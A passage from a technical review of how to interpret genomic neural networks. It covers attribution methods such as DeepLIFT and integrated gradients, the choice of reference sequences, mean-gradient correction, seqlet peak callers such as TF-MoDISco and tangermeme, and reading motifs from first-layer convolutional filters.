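| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 backward pass per reference | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | Every order of the inputs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Single deletions miss both motifs when either one is enough. When the model needs both, each motif gets full credit, so their scores add up to 4, twice the output. No method in the table shows that a and b depend on each other. Detecting that requires experiments that change both.

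Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences, 200 letters long, in which they had planted motifs of two transcription factors, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had neither, and the rest had only one. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences with both. For that task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 site a total score of zero or less in sequences that had both motifs. RevealCancel never did this, but using it throughout the network added noise. The best results came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. Gradient times input also showed the jumps described above. Its scores rose suddenly once a site matched the motif well enough and then hardly distinguished good matches from excellent ones, so some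 weak chance matches got high scores.

It is less clear how often any of this matters in real data. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which the paper took as a sign that saturation is uncommon there. tangermeme uses the Rescale rule, so it will probably divide credit unevenly between two motifs when a model needs both.

### Which output to explain

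A classifier's probability saturates at high logits. A mutation that lowers the logit by 1 reduces the probability from 0.82 to 0.62 if the logit starts at 1.5, but only from 0.998 to 0.993 if it starts at 6. Scores based on the probability would therefore make the same motif look almost irrelevant in the sequences with the highest predicted probabilities.

Contributions to the probability can also be misleading. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the logit is the sum of two inputs. The reference value of both inputs is zero, which gives a probability of 0.5. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the probability is almost 1, and they contribute 0.5 and 0. If both are 100, each contributes 0.25. The first input's contribution has halved, although its effect on the logit has doubled. They therefore recommend explaining the logit. Explaining the probability still makes sense if the question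 is whether a mutation would change the model's decision.

Some classifiers compute one logit per class and convert the logits to probabilities with a softmax. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. To remove such shared effects, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a letter's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. If a letter contributes 3 to the "bound" logit and 1 to the "not bound" logit, the average is 2, and the corrected contributions are 1 and −1.

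When a classifier has many separate labels, the user has to pick one to explain. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, explained Basset's highest-scoring cell type for each sequence. This is a sensible way to get clear maps, but two maps may explain different cell types, so we can learn little about either from a motif that appears in only one.

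A model that predicts a profile gives a value s(i) at each of perhaps 1,000 positions. For the BPNet networks, tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* reduces these to one number by first subtracting their mean and then calculating

Σ p(i) · s(i), where p(i) = e^(s(i)) / Σ e^(s(j)).

The weights p(i) are the predicted shares of the signal, so positions where the model predicts more signal count more. A plain average wouldn't work, because it is always zero once the mean has been subtracted. For models that predict the amount of signal directly, Majdandzic and colleagues used the plain average. According to Nagai and colleagues, another method, PISA, avoids choosing between the two averages by making a separate map for each position of the profile.

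### Which reference sequences, and how many

All contributions are relative to the reference. tangermeme recommends using biologically plausible sequences as references, chosen so that the model doesn't predict the activity in question for them. By default, it uses letter-pair shuffles of the input.

With only one shuffled reference, a position scores zero wherever the reference happens to have the same letter as the input, even in the middle of a motif, because there is no difference to explain. tangermeme shows this with two identical AP-1 sites in random DNA and 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles. As the number rises, the two sites' scores become more alike, and each extra shuffle makes less difference. It is sensible to use enough shuffles that the scores stop changing, and longer sequences should need more. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*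 (Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues, 2026) used 10 shuffles per gene on sequences of 12,400 letters. That looks like too few for reading a single gene's map, although the paper mostly averaged over many genes.

Because shuffling preserves composition, it also removes the overall effect of composition from the scores. For example, if a classifier's logit is the number of Gs and Cs, and a 1,000-letter sequence has 600 of them, every shuffled copy has the same logit, so the scores must add up to zero. Averaged over many shuffles, each G or C scores about 0.4 and each A or T about −0.6. Against a uniform reference, with 0.25 in each column, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 and add up to 100. Shuffled references are a good choice for finding motifs, but someone who relies on them could overlook that a classifier's confidence comes from GC content. Classifying shuffled sequences, as described earlier,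 would reveal this dependence.

The main alternatives to shuffling are artificial inputs:

| Reference | What the scores explain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copies of the input | The order of the letters | Removes the overall effect of composition |
| Uniform or background letter frequencies | Order and composition | No real sequence looks like this |
| All zeros | Everything, including the presence of any letter at all | The model may never have seen such an input |
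| Sequences from the other class | What distinguishes this sequence from that class | Depends on which examples one picks |

Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using either background frequencies or shuffled sequences as the reference. Jha and colleagues argue that an all-zero reference may be meaningless in genomics, where it is often unclear which input means "no signal", and that a contrasting class is more informative. To explain why brain tissue includes certain stretches of RNA, they compared them with a reference of stretches that all tissues include. Their model read prepared features such as motif counts and lengths, so the advice may not carry over fully to models that read raw sequence. According to tangermeme's tutorial, nobody knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate them.

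References can also limit the explanation to part of a sequence. If one shuffles only 25 letters around a site, the scores measure only what those letters add, and all other positions score zero by definition. Rockenbach and colleagues masked protein-coding stretches in their inputs and copied the masked stretches unchanged into every reference, so those positions got no score. A comparison of two outputs of a model on the same sequence should use identical references for both, because otherwise some of the difference between the maps comes from the shuffling.

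### From four letter scores to one

Gradients and ISM both produce a value for each letter at each position, including letters the sequence doesn't have there. Most later steps need one score per position, which can be calculated from these values in several ways.

Taking the value of the letter present keeps the sign and suits a logo. Other methods use all four values. *AttnGen* (2026), a DNA classifier, squares a position's gradient values, adds them and takes the square root. Rockenbach and colleagues add up the absolute values, and some analyses take the value with the largest magnitude. These scores have no sign, or a sign that may belong to an absent letter, and they rise wherever a mutation could create a motif. In the eight-letter network, position 7 scores −0.5 if we take the value of the letter present, but 1 if we take the value with the largest magnitude, which belongs to the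 absent G.

Average scores can also mislead. Rockenbach and colleagues found that the first 1,200 letters of a gene had higher average scores than the 5,000 letters before it, but replacing those 5,000 letters with random ones hurt the predictions far more than replacing the 1,200. Length could be part of the explanation, since many low scores can add up to more than a few high ones. Their maps also had a ripple that repeated about every 15 letters, because overlapping pooling windows connect some positions to more units in the next layer than others. They smoothed it away with a 75-letter window, which is fine for averages over genes but would blur a ten-letter motif.

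### Subtracting the mean gradient

One-hot encoding is one source of noise in gradients. The four entries at each position of a real sequence always add up to 1, so the network learns from the data how its output should change when one letter replaces another, but not when all four entries increase together. The gradient still has a component in that direction, but its value is arbitrary.

For example, suppose a model gives the letters A, C, G and T at some position the weights 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. If we add 0.8 to all four weights and subtract 0.8 from the bias, every prediction on real DNA stays the same, because exactly one letter is present at each position. But the gradient is now (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8), which makes a position that hardly matters look very important.

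Majdandzic and colleagues remove the arbitrary component. The direction in which all four entries rise equally is the unit vector n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). The part of a gradient G that lies along it is (G · n)n, and this has the mean of the four gradients in every entry. The corrected gradient is therefore

G_corrected(i, a) = G(i, a) − ¼ Σ G(i, b),

where the sum runs over the four letters b. For proteins, the mean is over twenty amino acids. In the example the mean is 0.8, and subtracting it gives back (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0). The difference between any two letters stays the same.

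| Position score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| Letter present, if it is A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Letter present, if it is G | 0.8 | 0 |

The corrected score of the letter present is three quarters of the average drop in output that the gradients predict when one of the other three letters replaces it. At position 3 of the eight-letter network, for instance, every replacement lowers the output by 1.5, so the corrected score is 1.125.

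To find out how much this matters, Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between each position's gradient and the space of inputs whose entries add up to 1. At an angle of zero there is nothing to correct, and at 90° the whole gradient is arbitrary. In the example it is about 85°. Large angles were common in convolutional networks trained on artificial sequences, and similarly so in networks trained on ChIP-seq data:

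| Angle | Share of positions above it | Share if gradients pointed in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

The last column follows from geometry alone. The measured shares are close to those values, which fits the idea that training does little to constrain this component. Most angles in the same data were near zero, but random directions in four dimensions also give mostly small angles. The angles therefore seem to be weak evidence for the more favourable interpretation by Majdandzic and colleagues, that what the networks learn is largely confined to the space of real inputs.

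The main test used 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. The positives contained three to five motifs from a set belonging to five proteins, and the negatives contained motifs from a much larger pool. The team trained four network designs 50 times each and compared the scores with the known positions of the motifs. The correction consistently improved the agreement between the two on three measures, for saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over several references).

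For real ChIP-seq data on ten proteins, the positions that truly matter are unknown, so the average saliency map of 50 networks served as a stand-in. Correcting a single network's map brought it closer to this average, especially at positions with large angles. The correction therefore reduces differences between networks, though the average itself could be wrong if all 50 share the same error. Corrected maps also tended to look cleaner for Basset and for models of enhancer activity and ATAC-seq signal.

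The correction takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse, so Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying it. The effect is often small because many large angles occur where the scores are low. It helps most when all four gradients have the same sign, and it doesn't reduce other kinds of noise. ISM doesn't need the correction because it only evaluates real sequences.

The same reasoning counts against all-zero references. In the example above, adding 0.8 to the weights and subtracting it from the bias changes the output for an all-zero input by −0.8, so contributions measured from that input depend on an arbitrary choice. *Not Just a Black Box* dealt with this by first adjusting the filters so that an all-zero input has the same effect as the average of the four letters. A real reference sequence avoids the problem because the score is the multiplier of the input's letter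 minus the multiplier of the reference's letter, so anything added to all four multipliers cancels out.

Later work places the correction in a broader theory. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study models whose parameters can change without changing any prediction. Physicists call such changes gauge freedoms, and "fixing the gauge" means adding a rule that leaves only one set of values. *Gaugefixer*, which describes software for this, starts with a sequence of one letter, either A, with an activity of 0, or B, with an activity of 2. A model that adds a constant to the letter's effect can fit these activities with a constant of 0 and effects of 0 and 2, or with a constant of 1 and effects of −1 and 1.

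The description with effects of −1 and 1 uses what Posfai and colleagues call the zero-sum gauge, where the effects at each position add up to zero. Subtracting the mean gradient at each position puts a saliency map into this gauge. ISM results are in the wild-type gauge, where the letter present has an effect of zero and the effect of any other letter is the change from it. Comparing the two kinds of map directly is a mistake, but converting between them is easy. At position 7 of the eight-letter network, ISM gives 0, 0, 1.5 and 0 for A, C, G and T. Subtracting their mean, 0.375, gives −0.375, −0.375, 1.125 and −0.375, which exactly match the corrected gradients at that position.

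### Checking that the scores add up

For any single reference, DeepLIFT scores must add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the reference. tangermeme checks this sum to catch a programming error that is otherwise easy to miss. DeepLIFT software keeps a list of nonlinear operations, such as the ReLU, and replaces their gradients with multipliers. If a nonlinear operation isn't on the list, the software treats it as linear and uses its ordinary gradient. If the ReLU in the saturated example had been missing from the list, both copies would have scored 0, and the total would have differed from the change in output by 1.

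The demonstration uses a BPNet model of binding by the transcription factor GATA2. The input is a random sequence of 2,114 letters with a strong site, AGATAAG, in the middle, and the references are 20 shuffled copies. The model predicts a total count and a profile. Reducing the profile to one number involves multiplying each value by its predicted share, an operation that wasn't on the list.

| Output explained | Discrepancy between the sum of the scores and the change in output |
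|---|---|
| Total count | Below 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Profile, operation not on the list | 0.66 to 1.40 |
| Profile, operation added to the list | Below 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The faulty scores looked plausible because they showed a clear GATA motif, although it was too tall. The error mattered more with a weaker site, GATAA, where the faulty scores still showed a motif but the correct scores showed none, and the predicted profile had almost no bump. An analyst relying on the faulty scores would have reported binding that the model didn't predict.

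tangermeme prints a warning when the discrepancy is large. Captum, a general-purpose library that many people use for the same purpose, produced the same faulty scores without one. Captum's optional check can also raise a false alarm. It reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 for scores that were correct, because it ran after a step that adjusts the letter scores for one-hot inputs. The check is valid only before that step, and only for each reference separately, before averaging.

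Small discrepancies come from rounding. They rose to about 10⁻⁴ on a graphics processor and fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ with more precise arithmetic. By tangermeme's rule of thumb, discrepancies regularly above 0.01 point to a missing operation. The size of the prediction also matters, since a discrepancy of 10⁻⁵ is serious if the output is that small. Another common cause is forgetting to disable dropout, a training technique that switches off random units.

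Integrated gradients should pass the same test. When it doesn't, the line usually has too few points, as when five points gave 0.8 instead of 1. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with several references, the scores should add up to the output minus the references' average output. Gradients and ISM have no equivalent check, because their scores don't have to add up to anything. A correct total doesn't guarantee that the credit went to the right positions. For min(a, b), both the Rescale rule's scores of 0 and 2 and RevealCancel's scores of 1 and 1 pass the test.

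## Finding peaks in the importance scores

Most positions in a sequence have importance scores that are small but not zero. Before looking for motifs, one has to find the importance peaks, the short stretches whose scores stand out from this background. In most software, these peaks are called seqlets, and a program that finds them is a caller. tangermeme's *Seqlet Calling and Downstream Analyses* describes the task as "somewhat subjective" because seqlets have no clear definition. Two callers can return very different lists of seqlets from the same scores.

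### Simple rules

Suppose a sequence of 12 letters has these scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model uses a motif at positions 4 to 6, and the 0.9 at position 9 is noise.

The simplest rule takes the k highest-scoring positions. The published analysis of WTKO-CNN, a convolutional classifier, does this with k = 3. Here, that rule selects position 9, which is the isolated spike, and positions 5 and 4, which belong to the same motif, but it misses the motif's third letter. Taking a fixed share of positions has a similar problem. *Deep Sequence Model for Genome Wide Discovery of Coding and Regulatory Element* (2026) marks the top 25% of positions as highly important, but this rule would mark just as many if the network had learned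 nothing.

A fixed cutoff at least lets the number of positions vary. In *Characterizing Promoter and Enhancer Sequences by a Deep Learning Method*, Zeng, Park and Nakai (2021) divided each saliency score by the total for its sequence and called a position important if the result was above 1/length, which was 0.002 for their 500-letter sequences. They reasoned that every letter of a random sequence contributes equally. However, 1/length is the average of the normalised scores, so noise alone can put positions above it. If the scores were the absolute values of normally distributed noise, about 42% of positions would pass.

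In the 12-letter example, the rule selects positions 4, 5, 6 and 9. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, 68% of the selected positions were G or C in one dataset and 74% in the other, and the team found no significant transcription factor motifs among them. The classifier may well have relied on GC content, since the promoters in both datasets had much more of it than the enhancers. But the cutoff was so low that the selected positions could include enough background to make a motif hard to detect.

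Adding up neighbouring scores works better, because a motif usually has several important letters close together. In the example, the sums for windows three letters wide, starting at positions 1 to 10, are 0.1, 0.7, 1.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The window with the highest sum, 1.8, starts at position 4 and covers exactly the motif. The result depends on the window's width, however. The best six-letter window covers positions 4 to 9, with a sum of 2.7, and merges the motif with the spike.

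Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, used the best window to test whether importance scores recover known motifs. They explained language models of DNA rather than convolutional classifiers, but the rule is the same. They set the window's width to the motif's length, L, and measured how much of the motif it covered. In a sequence of N letters, a randomly placed window covers on average a share of about

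L / (N − L + 1).

The coverage expected by chance is 3.8% for CTCF's 19-letter motif in a 512-letter sequence, or 7.0% after allowing for binding sites' tendency to be near the middle. The best window covered 59% of the CTCF motif on average, far more than chance, but only 0.9% of SP1's. In most sequences it covered nearly all of the motif or almost none.

The best-window rule also returns exactly one stretch per sequence, even if the sequence has no motifs or several. To return any number of stretches, we need a cutoff for the sums, and to choose it we need to know what sums noise would produce.

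### TF-MoDISco's caller

The program TF-MoDISco groups importance peaks into motifs, so it has to find the peaks first. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program adds up the scores in every window of a fixed width, moving along one letter at a time. The default width in tangermeme's version of the peak caller is 21 letters.

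The program then compares these sums with a null distribution, the sums expected from noise alone. The user can supply one by shuffling the sequences while preserving the counts of adjacent letter pairs, scoring them with the same model and summing the scores in the same way. Supplying one seems the better option, because it measures the noise in that particular model's scores.

If the user doesn't supply a null distribution, the program fits a Laplace curve, which falls off exponentially on either side of a central peak. It assumes that most of the small sums are noise. It centres the sums on their most common value, fits a separate curve to each of 19 percentiles of the positive sums, from the 5th to the 95th, and keeps the curve that falls fastest. It repeats this for the negative sums because the noise may not be symmetric. According to kundajelab's *Releases*, the original software's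 release notes, an earlier fitting method often put the noise curve above the distribution of the actual sums, even though there can't be more noise windows than windows in total.

The next step is to choose a cutoff with an acceptable false discovery rate, the expected share of selected windows that are noise. If there are equal numbers of null and real windows in total, the estimated rate is the number of null windows above the cutoff divided by the number of real windows above it. For example, 40 null windows and 400 real ones give an estimate of 10%. This is an average over all the selected windows, so the weakest ones can be much less reliable. If all 40 null windows but only 60 of the real ones are just above the cutoff, the estimated rate among those 60 is about 67%.

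TF-MoDISco therefore estimates the share of noise separately at each window sum. It labels real windows 1 and null windows 0, gives the two groups equal total weight, and fits an isotonic regression. For positive sums, this is a curve that never falls as the sum increases. It estimates the probability that a window with a given sum comes from the real scores rather than the null. The cutoff is the smallest sum at which the estimated share of noise is acceptable.

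The default limit is 20%. It used to be 5%, but according to the release notes, that limit tended to miss weak binding sites even when the null distribution fitted well. CREsted, another package that runs TF-MoDISco, defaults to a 5% limit and a 20-letter window. A paper that reports using "default settings" should therefore also name the package.

Another rule can override the false discovery rate. If fewer than 3% of windows pass, the program lowers the cutoff until 3% do, and if more than 20% pass, it raises the cutoff. A single sequence of 2,000 letters has 1,980 windows, so about 60 must pass even if the scores are pure noise. After such an adjustment, the 20% limit on the false discovery rate no longer describes the selected windows.

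Finally, the program removes redundant windows from those that passed. In each sequence, it takes the window with the largest absolute sum and extends it on both sides, by 10 letters each in tangermeme's version. It discards every other window that would overlap this stretch by more than 50% after the same extension, then repeats the process with the remaining windows until none are left. The extended windows are the importance peaks, each 41 letters long with these settings.

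### The recursive caller

tangermeme also has a caller of its own, which looks for stretches of different lengths, from 4 to 25 letters by default. tangermeme's *seqlet* page describes the steps. The caller first estimates, for each length, how the sums of scores are distributed. It then gives every possible stretch a p-value, which is the estimated chance that a background stretch of the same length has at least as high a sum. An importance peak is the longest stretch that has a p-value below the threshold, 0.01 by default, and contains only shorter stretches that are also below it. The shorter stretches count only if they have the minimum length.

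The 12-letter example shows why the condition on shorter stretches matters. Let the minimum length be two, and suppose the background gives cutoffs of 1.0 for two letters, 1.3 for three, 1.5 for four and 1.9 for six:

| Stretch | Sum | Cutoff | Stretches inside it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | None to check | Passes, but 4–6 is longer |
| 4–6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4–5 and 5–6 both pass | Importance peak |
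| 3–6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3–4 has a sum of only 0.7 | Rejected |
| 4–9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 7–8 has a sum of 0 | Rejected |
| 8–9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | None to check | Rejected |

A rule that took the longest stretch below the threshold would choose 4–9 over 4–6, because the high scores at both ends offset the zeros in between.

The condition doesn't always exclude isolated spikes. If the score at position 9 were 5 instead of 0.9, both two-letter stretches containing it would pass, and so would positions 8–10. With the default minimum of four letters, one extremely high score can produce an importance peak of seven letters, since every four-letter stretch inside it includes the spike.

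### Two callers on the same sequence

tangermeme's *Tutorial A4* runs both callers on a random sequence of 2,000 letters with three planted sites. Two are identical AP-1 sites, and the third belongs to YY1, another transcription factor. The scores are DeepLIFT/SHAP scores from Beluga, a later version of DeepSEA, for an output that predicts DNA accessibility. The recursive caller found five stretches and TF-MoDISco's caller found 19:

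| | Recursive caller: positions | Sum | p-value | TF-MoDISco's caller: positions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AP-1 site | 962–967 | 0.358 | 0.0067 | 941–982 | 0.685 |
| Second AP-1 site | 998–1002 | 0.279 | 0.0086 | 975–1016 | 0.624 |
| YY1 site | 1033–1039 | 0.446 | 0.0048 | 1021–1062 | 0.789 |
| Other calls | 932–937 | −0.021 | 0.0053 | 16 more, the strongest at 1000–1041 | 0.147 |
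| | 1578–1583 | −0.024 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | | |

(The last position of each range is not part of the stretch.)

Both callers found all three sites. TF-MoDISco made extra calls because it requires at least 3% of windows to pass, and this sequence has too few strong stretches to meet that minimum. The extra calls are easy to remove here because the sums drop from 0.624 to 0.147 after the third call. The fourth call partly repeats the YY1 call, sharing 20 of its 41 letters, just under the 50% overlap limit.

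The recursive caller's most significant result, the stretch at 1578–1583, is clearly wrong. It has by far the smallest p-value, but its sum is less than a tenth the size of the weakest real site's. The tutorial attributes this to the small background. The caller compared negative stretches only with other negative stretches, and this one sequence had few of them. The p-value of 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ can't be a real estimate, because 2,000 background stretches are too few to estimate a probability below about 1 in 2,000. It is probably a rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The tutorial recommends using more sequences, or also requiring a minimum size for the sum.

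*Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) compared TF-MoDISco's caller with the recursive caller on 100 random sequences of 2,114 letters, each with CACGTG, the site of the transcription factor MYC, planted in the middle. The scores came from a BPNet model of MYC binding, and only the six planted letters counted as correct. Both callers marked letters outside the planted site, but TF-MoDISco's marked much more of each sequence than the recursive caller did, even at a lenient threshold of 0.125.

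He then measured precision (the share of marked letters that were correct) and recall (the share of correct letters that were marked) over a range of thresholds for the recursive caller. TF-MoDISco's result fell close to this curve, so the two callers may differ more in how lenient they are than in what they detect. The test penalises long calls, since even a 41-letter call centred perfectly on a six-letter site has a precision of only 15%. Some of the "wrong" letters may also affect the model's output, because random sequences as long as the ones tested contain an additional CACGTG by chance about once in every two sequences.

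The choice between the callers mostly depends on the next step. TF-MoDISco can tolerate long or false calls because it later trims its motifs and discards stretches that don't fit any group. Someone marking up individual sequences, or counting the sites in each, has no such filter, so the recursive caller is probably better. On 9,958 MYC-bound regions with a threshold of 0.001, the recursive caller found an average of 1.4 importance peaks per region for the BPNet model and 1.6 for Beluga.

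### What the p-value means

The p-value of an importance peak compares one stretch with other stretches in the same model's scores. It is not the probability that the stretch is a false call, and it does not show whether a protein binds there. If a classifier relies on a laboratory artefact, its importance scores will peak at the artefact with very low p-values.

The caller also tests about 44,000 stretches of 4 to 25 letters in a sequence of 2,000 letters, so about 440 would pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance. The condition on shorter stretches and the ban on overlaps remove most of these, but the threshold does not determine how many false calls remain. The background usually includes the motifs too, so a site that occurs in every sequence can have a higher p-value than an equally strong site that is rare.

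p-values also depend on the software version. tangermeme's *Release History* explains that the caller used to count how often each sum occurred among the stretches of a given length. Since version 1.0.0, it has instead calculated the distribution for each length from the distribution for shorter lengths. This seems to treat neighbouring scores as independent draws. They aren't independent in a convolutional network, where one filter covers several letters, so the new p-values may be too small for stretches of moderately high scores. The current version also finds only positive stretches, so it would not reproduce all five calls in the tutorial.

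An error in the code had a larger effect. It was found in TF-MInDi, a package that groups importance peaks by transcription factor family and had adapted tangermeme's caller. According to TF-MInDi's *Changelog*, the caller sorts scores into 1,000 equal bins between the lowest and highest score in the dataset. In a large dataset, one extreme score can make the bins so wide that most positions fall into the lowest one. The code failed to subtract that bin when calculating p-values, so with 74% of positions in it, no stretch could have a p-value below 0.74⁴, or about 0.3. Users saw no peaks at any ordinary threshold and then very many at a slightly more lenient one. Version 2.0.0 of TF-MInDi corrects this. On two small test datasets, the correction changed the number of calls by only one each, so a test on a few sequences would not have revealed the error.

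### Other ways to set the boundaries

The same version of TF-MInDi offers several callers, listed with their settings on its *tfmindi.pp.extract_seqlets* page. The default is a modified recursive caller. It smooths the scores over nine letters, divides them by the 99th percentile of their sequence, and finds stretches of high absolute score. The division keeps a few sequences with very high scores from dominating the background. But it also makes the noise in a sequence without motifs look as large as the motifs in other sequences, so it seems sensible to leave out sequences for which the model predicts nothing.

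| Caller | How it works | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | Starts where a score is above a high cutoff and extends the stretch while scores stay above a lower one | 2.5 to start, 1.0 to extend |
| Local contrast | Looks for windows that stand out from their surroundings, at several widths | Windows of 10, 16 and 24 letters |
| Wavelet–Otsu | Removes fine-scale noise, then chooses the cutoff that best splits the scores into a low and a high group | Cutoff multiplied by 1.7 |

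On the 12-letter example, hysteresis with cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.3 starts a stretch at position 5 and extends it to positions 4 and 6. It also starts a stretch at the spike but can't extend it, so a minimum length of three would remove the spike. TF-MInDi's setting for merging nearby stretches could keep the spike by joining it to the motif, because the default gap is two letters, the same as the distance between them.

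Local contrast should help when background scores vary along the sequence, for example when they are higher throughout a GC-rich half. A single cutoff for the whole sequence would then select too much in that half and too little in the other. Otsu's method doesn't require the user to set a cutoff, but it always splits the scores into two groups, even when they are all noise.

TF-MInDi reports a "score" for each importance peak, whose meaning depends on the caller. For the recursive callers it is −log₁₀ of the p-value, so 2 means a p-value of 0.01. For the others it is a caller-specific measure of confidence, so a 2 from hysteresis can't be compared with a 2 from the recursive caller. Another option fits known motifs directly to the importance scores instead of searching for unnamed stretches, so it can't find new motifs.

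### Negative peaks and uncertain edges

A negative importance peak is a stretch of sequence that lowers the classifier's output. In a classifier of accessible DNA, it could be the binding site of a protein that closes DNA, or a pattern that was common in the negative examples. If a classifier compares two cell types, its negative peaks may be the motifs of the second cell type, and a caller that finds only positive peaks would miss them. tfmodisco-lite, the current version of TF-MoDISco, looks for high absolute scores, then separates positive from negative peaks before grouping them.

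The usual solution with the recursive caller is to run it on absolute scores, then add up the original scores within each stretch to recover the sign. This can produce false calls where the scores alternate. For example, the scores 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 2. Discarding any stretch whose original sum is close to zero helps avoid these calls. Neither recovering the sign nor this filter works on position scores that have no sign, such as the root of the summed squares.

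The edges of an importance peak are less certain than its centre. In the tutorial, the recursive caller marked five letters of one AP-1 site and four of the other, although the planted sites were identical and the motif has seven letters. One weak letter near the end of a site is enough to make a four-letter stretch fail, so the call stops short. Where a site ends isn't obvious to a person either. For example, the tutorial's YY1 site might include the GCGGG at its end, or even the CTA after that.

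tangermeme lets the user add a fixed number of letters to both sides after calling, and the tutorial adds five. The sum and the p-value still refer to the original stretch, and neighbouring calls may now overlap. For comparison with a motif database, a few extra letters do less harm than missing ones, because the outer letters may be what distinguishes two similar motifs. The length of a single call is therefore poor evidence of a motif's length. Clustering many copies of the same site gives a better estimate.

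### Running the caller on shuffled sequences

The most useful check is to repeat the procedure on shuffled copies of the sequences that keep the same letter-pair counts, using the same model, scoring method and peak-caller settings. If the caller finds 3,000 peaks in 1,000 real sequences and 600 in their shuffled copies, roughly a fifth of the peaks in the real sequences could be noise.

The cutoff has to be set on the real sequences and applied unchanged to the shuffled ones. A peak caller that estimates a new background from the shuffled scores will adapt to their lower level and find peaks again, and TF-MoDISco will always find some because of its 3% rule. The easiest way to avoid this is to save the smallest window sum that passed in the real sequences and count the shuffled windows of the same width that exceed it.

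One can also use the shuffled sequences to set the cutoff, by taking the highest window sum in each shuffled copy and choosing the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. A sequence without any real signal then has about a 5% chance of producing any importance peak, even though thousands of stretches are tested. This cutoff is stricter than a false discovery rate of 20% and will miss more weak sites, so it suits claims about a single sequence better than a search for motifs across thousands of sequences.

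Shuffling sometimes creates a binding site by chance, and a good model should respond to it. Counting every peak in a shuffled sequence as noise therefore tends to overestimate the number of false calls. The control can also underestimate that number if the classifier was trained with shuffled negatives. It may have learned to recognise shuffled DNA itself, in which case its scores on shuffled copies would be a poor measure of its noise on real DNA. For such a classifier, real stretches of genome that are neither bound nor accessible make a better control.

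## Reading motifs from first-layer filters

A first-layer filter has the same shape as a PWM, so the quickest way to look for motifs is to inspect the filters directly, without computing importance scores. Most networks have at most a few hundred first-layer filters, and these are the same for every sequence, so inspecting them gives a global explanation. How well this works depends mostly on the network's design.

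### Turning a filter into a motif

One way is to read the weights directly. This has a problem that also affects gradients, which is that adding a constant to all four weights at a position and subtracting it from the bias changes no prediction on real DNA. In the eight-letter network, the first row of the TGA filter has weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 for A, C, G and T. Dividing each weight by the row's total would give T a share of −200%, which is meaningless. Adding 5 to all four weights first would change T's share to 37%.

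A softmax removes this problem, because a constant added to all four weights cancels out. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* uses a similar operation. But the result still depends on the size of the weights, so the weights show which letters a filter prefers but not how strict a motif it represents. For example, we could double the filter's weights and bias and halve the weight that the final layer gives it, without changing any prediction. T's share would then rise from 0.87 to 0.99, and its stack in the logo would grow from 1.2 to 1.9 bits.

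The more common way is to collect the stretches of sequence that activate the filter most and count their letters. A filter's activation is its output after the ReLU. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, did it like this:

1. Slide the filter along every test sequence and find its highest activation in each.
2. Discard sequences where this is below 70% of the highest activation the filter could possibly reach.
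3. From each remaining sequence, cut out the letters under the filter at that point.
4. Line up these stretches, calculate the frequency of each letter at each position, and draw a logo.

Thresholds vary a lot. *PlantDeepMeth* uses 50% of the highest activation observed and *DeepGeSeq* uses 90%, while *CacPred* accepts the best stretch of each sequence if its activation is above zero. Zhang and Hamada (2018), in *DeepM6ASeq*, weight each stretch by its activation. The choice affects how strict the motif looks. The TGA filter has an activation of 4 for TGA, 1 for the nine three-letter words with one mismatch, and 0 for everything else. If all three-letter words are equally common and we count every match, the results are:

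| Method | Words counted | Frequency of T at the first position |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of the maximum | TGA | 1.00 |
| Anything above zero | TGA and nine others | 0.70 |
| Anything above zero, weighted by activation | TGA and nine others | 0.77 |
| Softmax of the weights | None | 0.87 |

The threshold matters less for recognising the motif. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) tried thresholds from 10% to 90% and found little difference in how many filters matched the right motifs.

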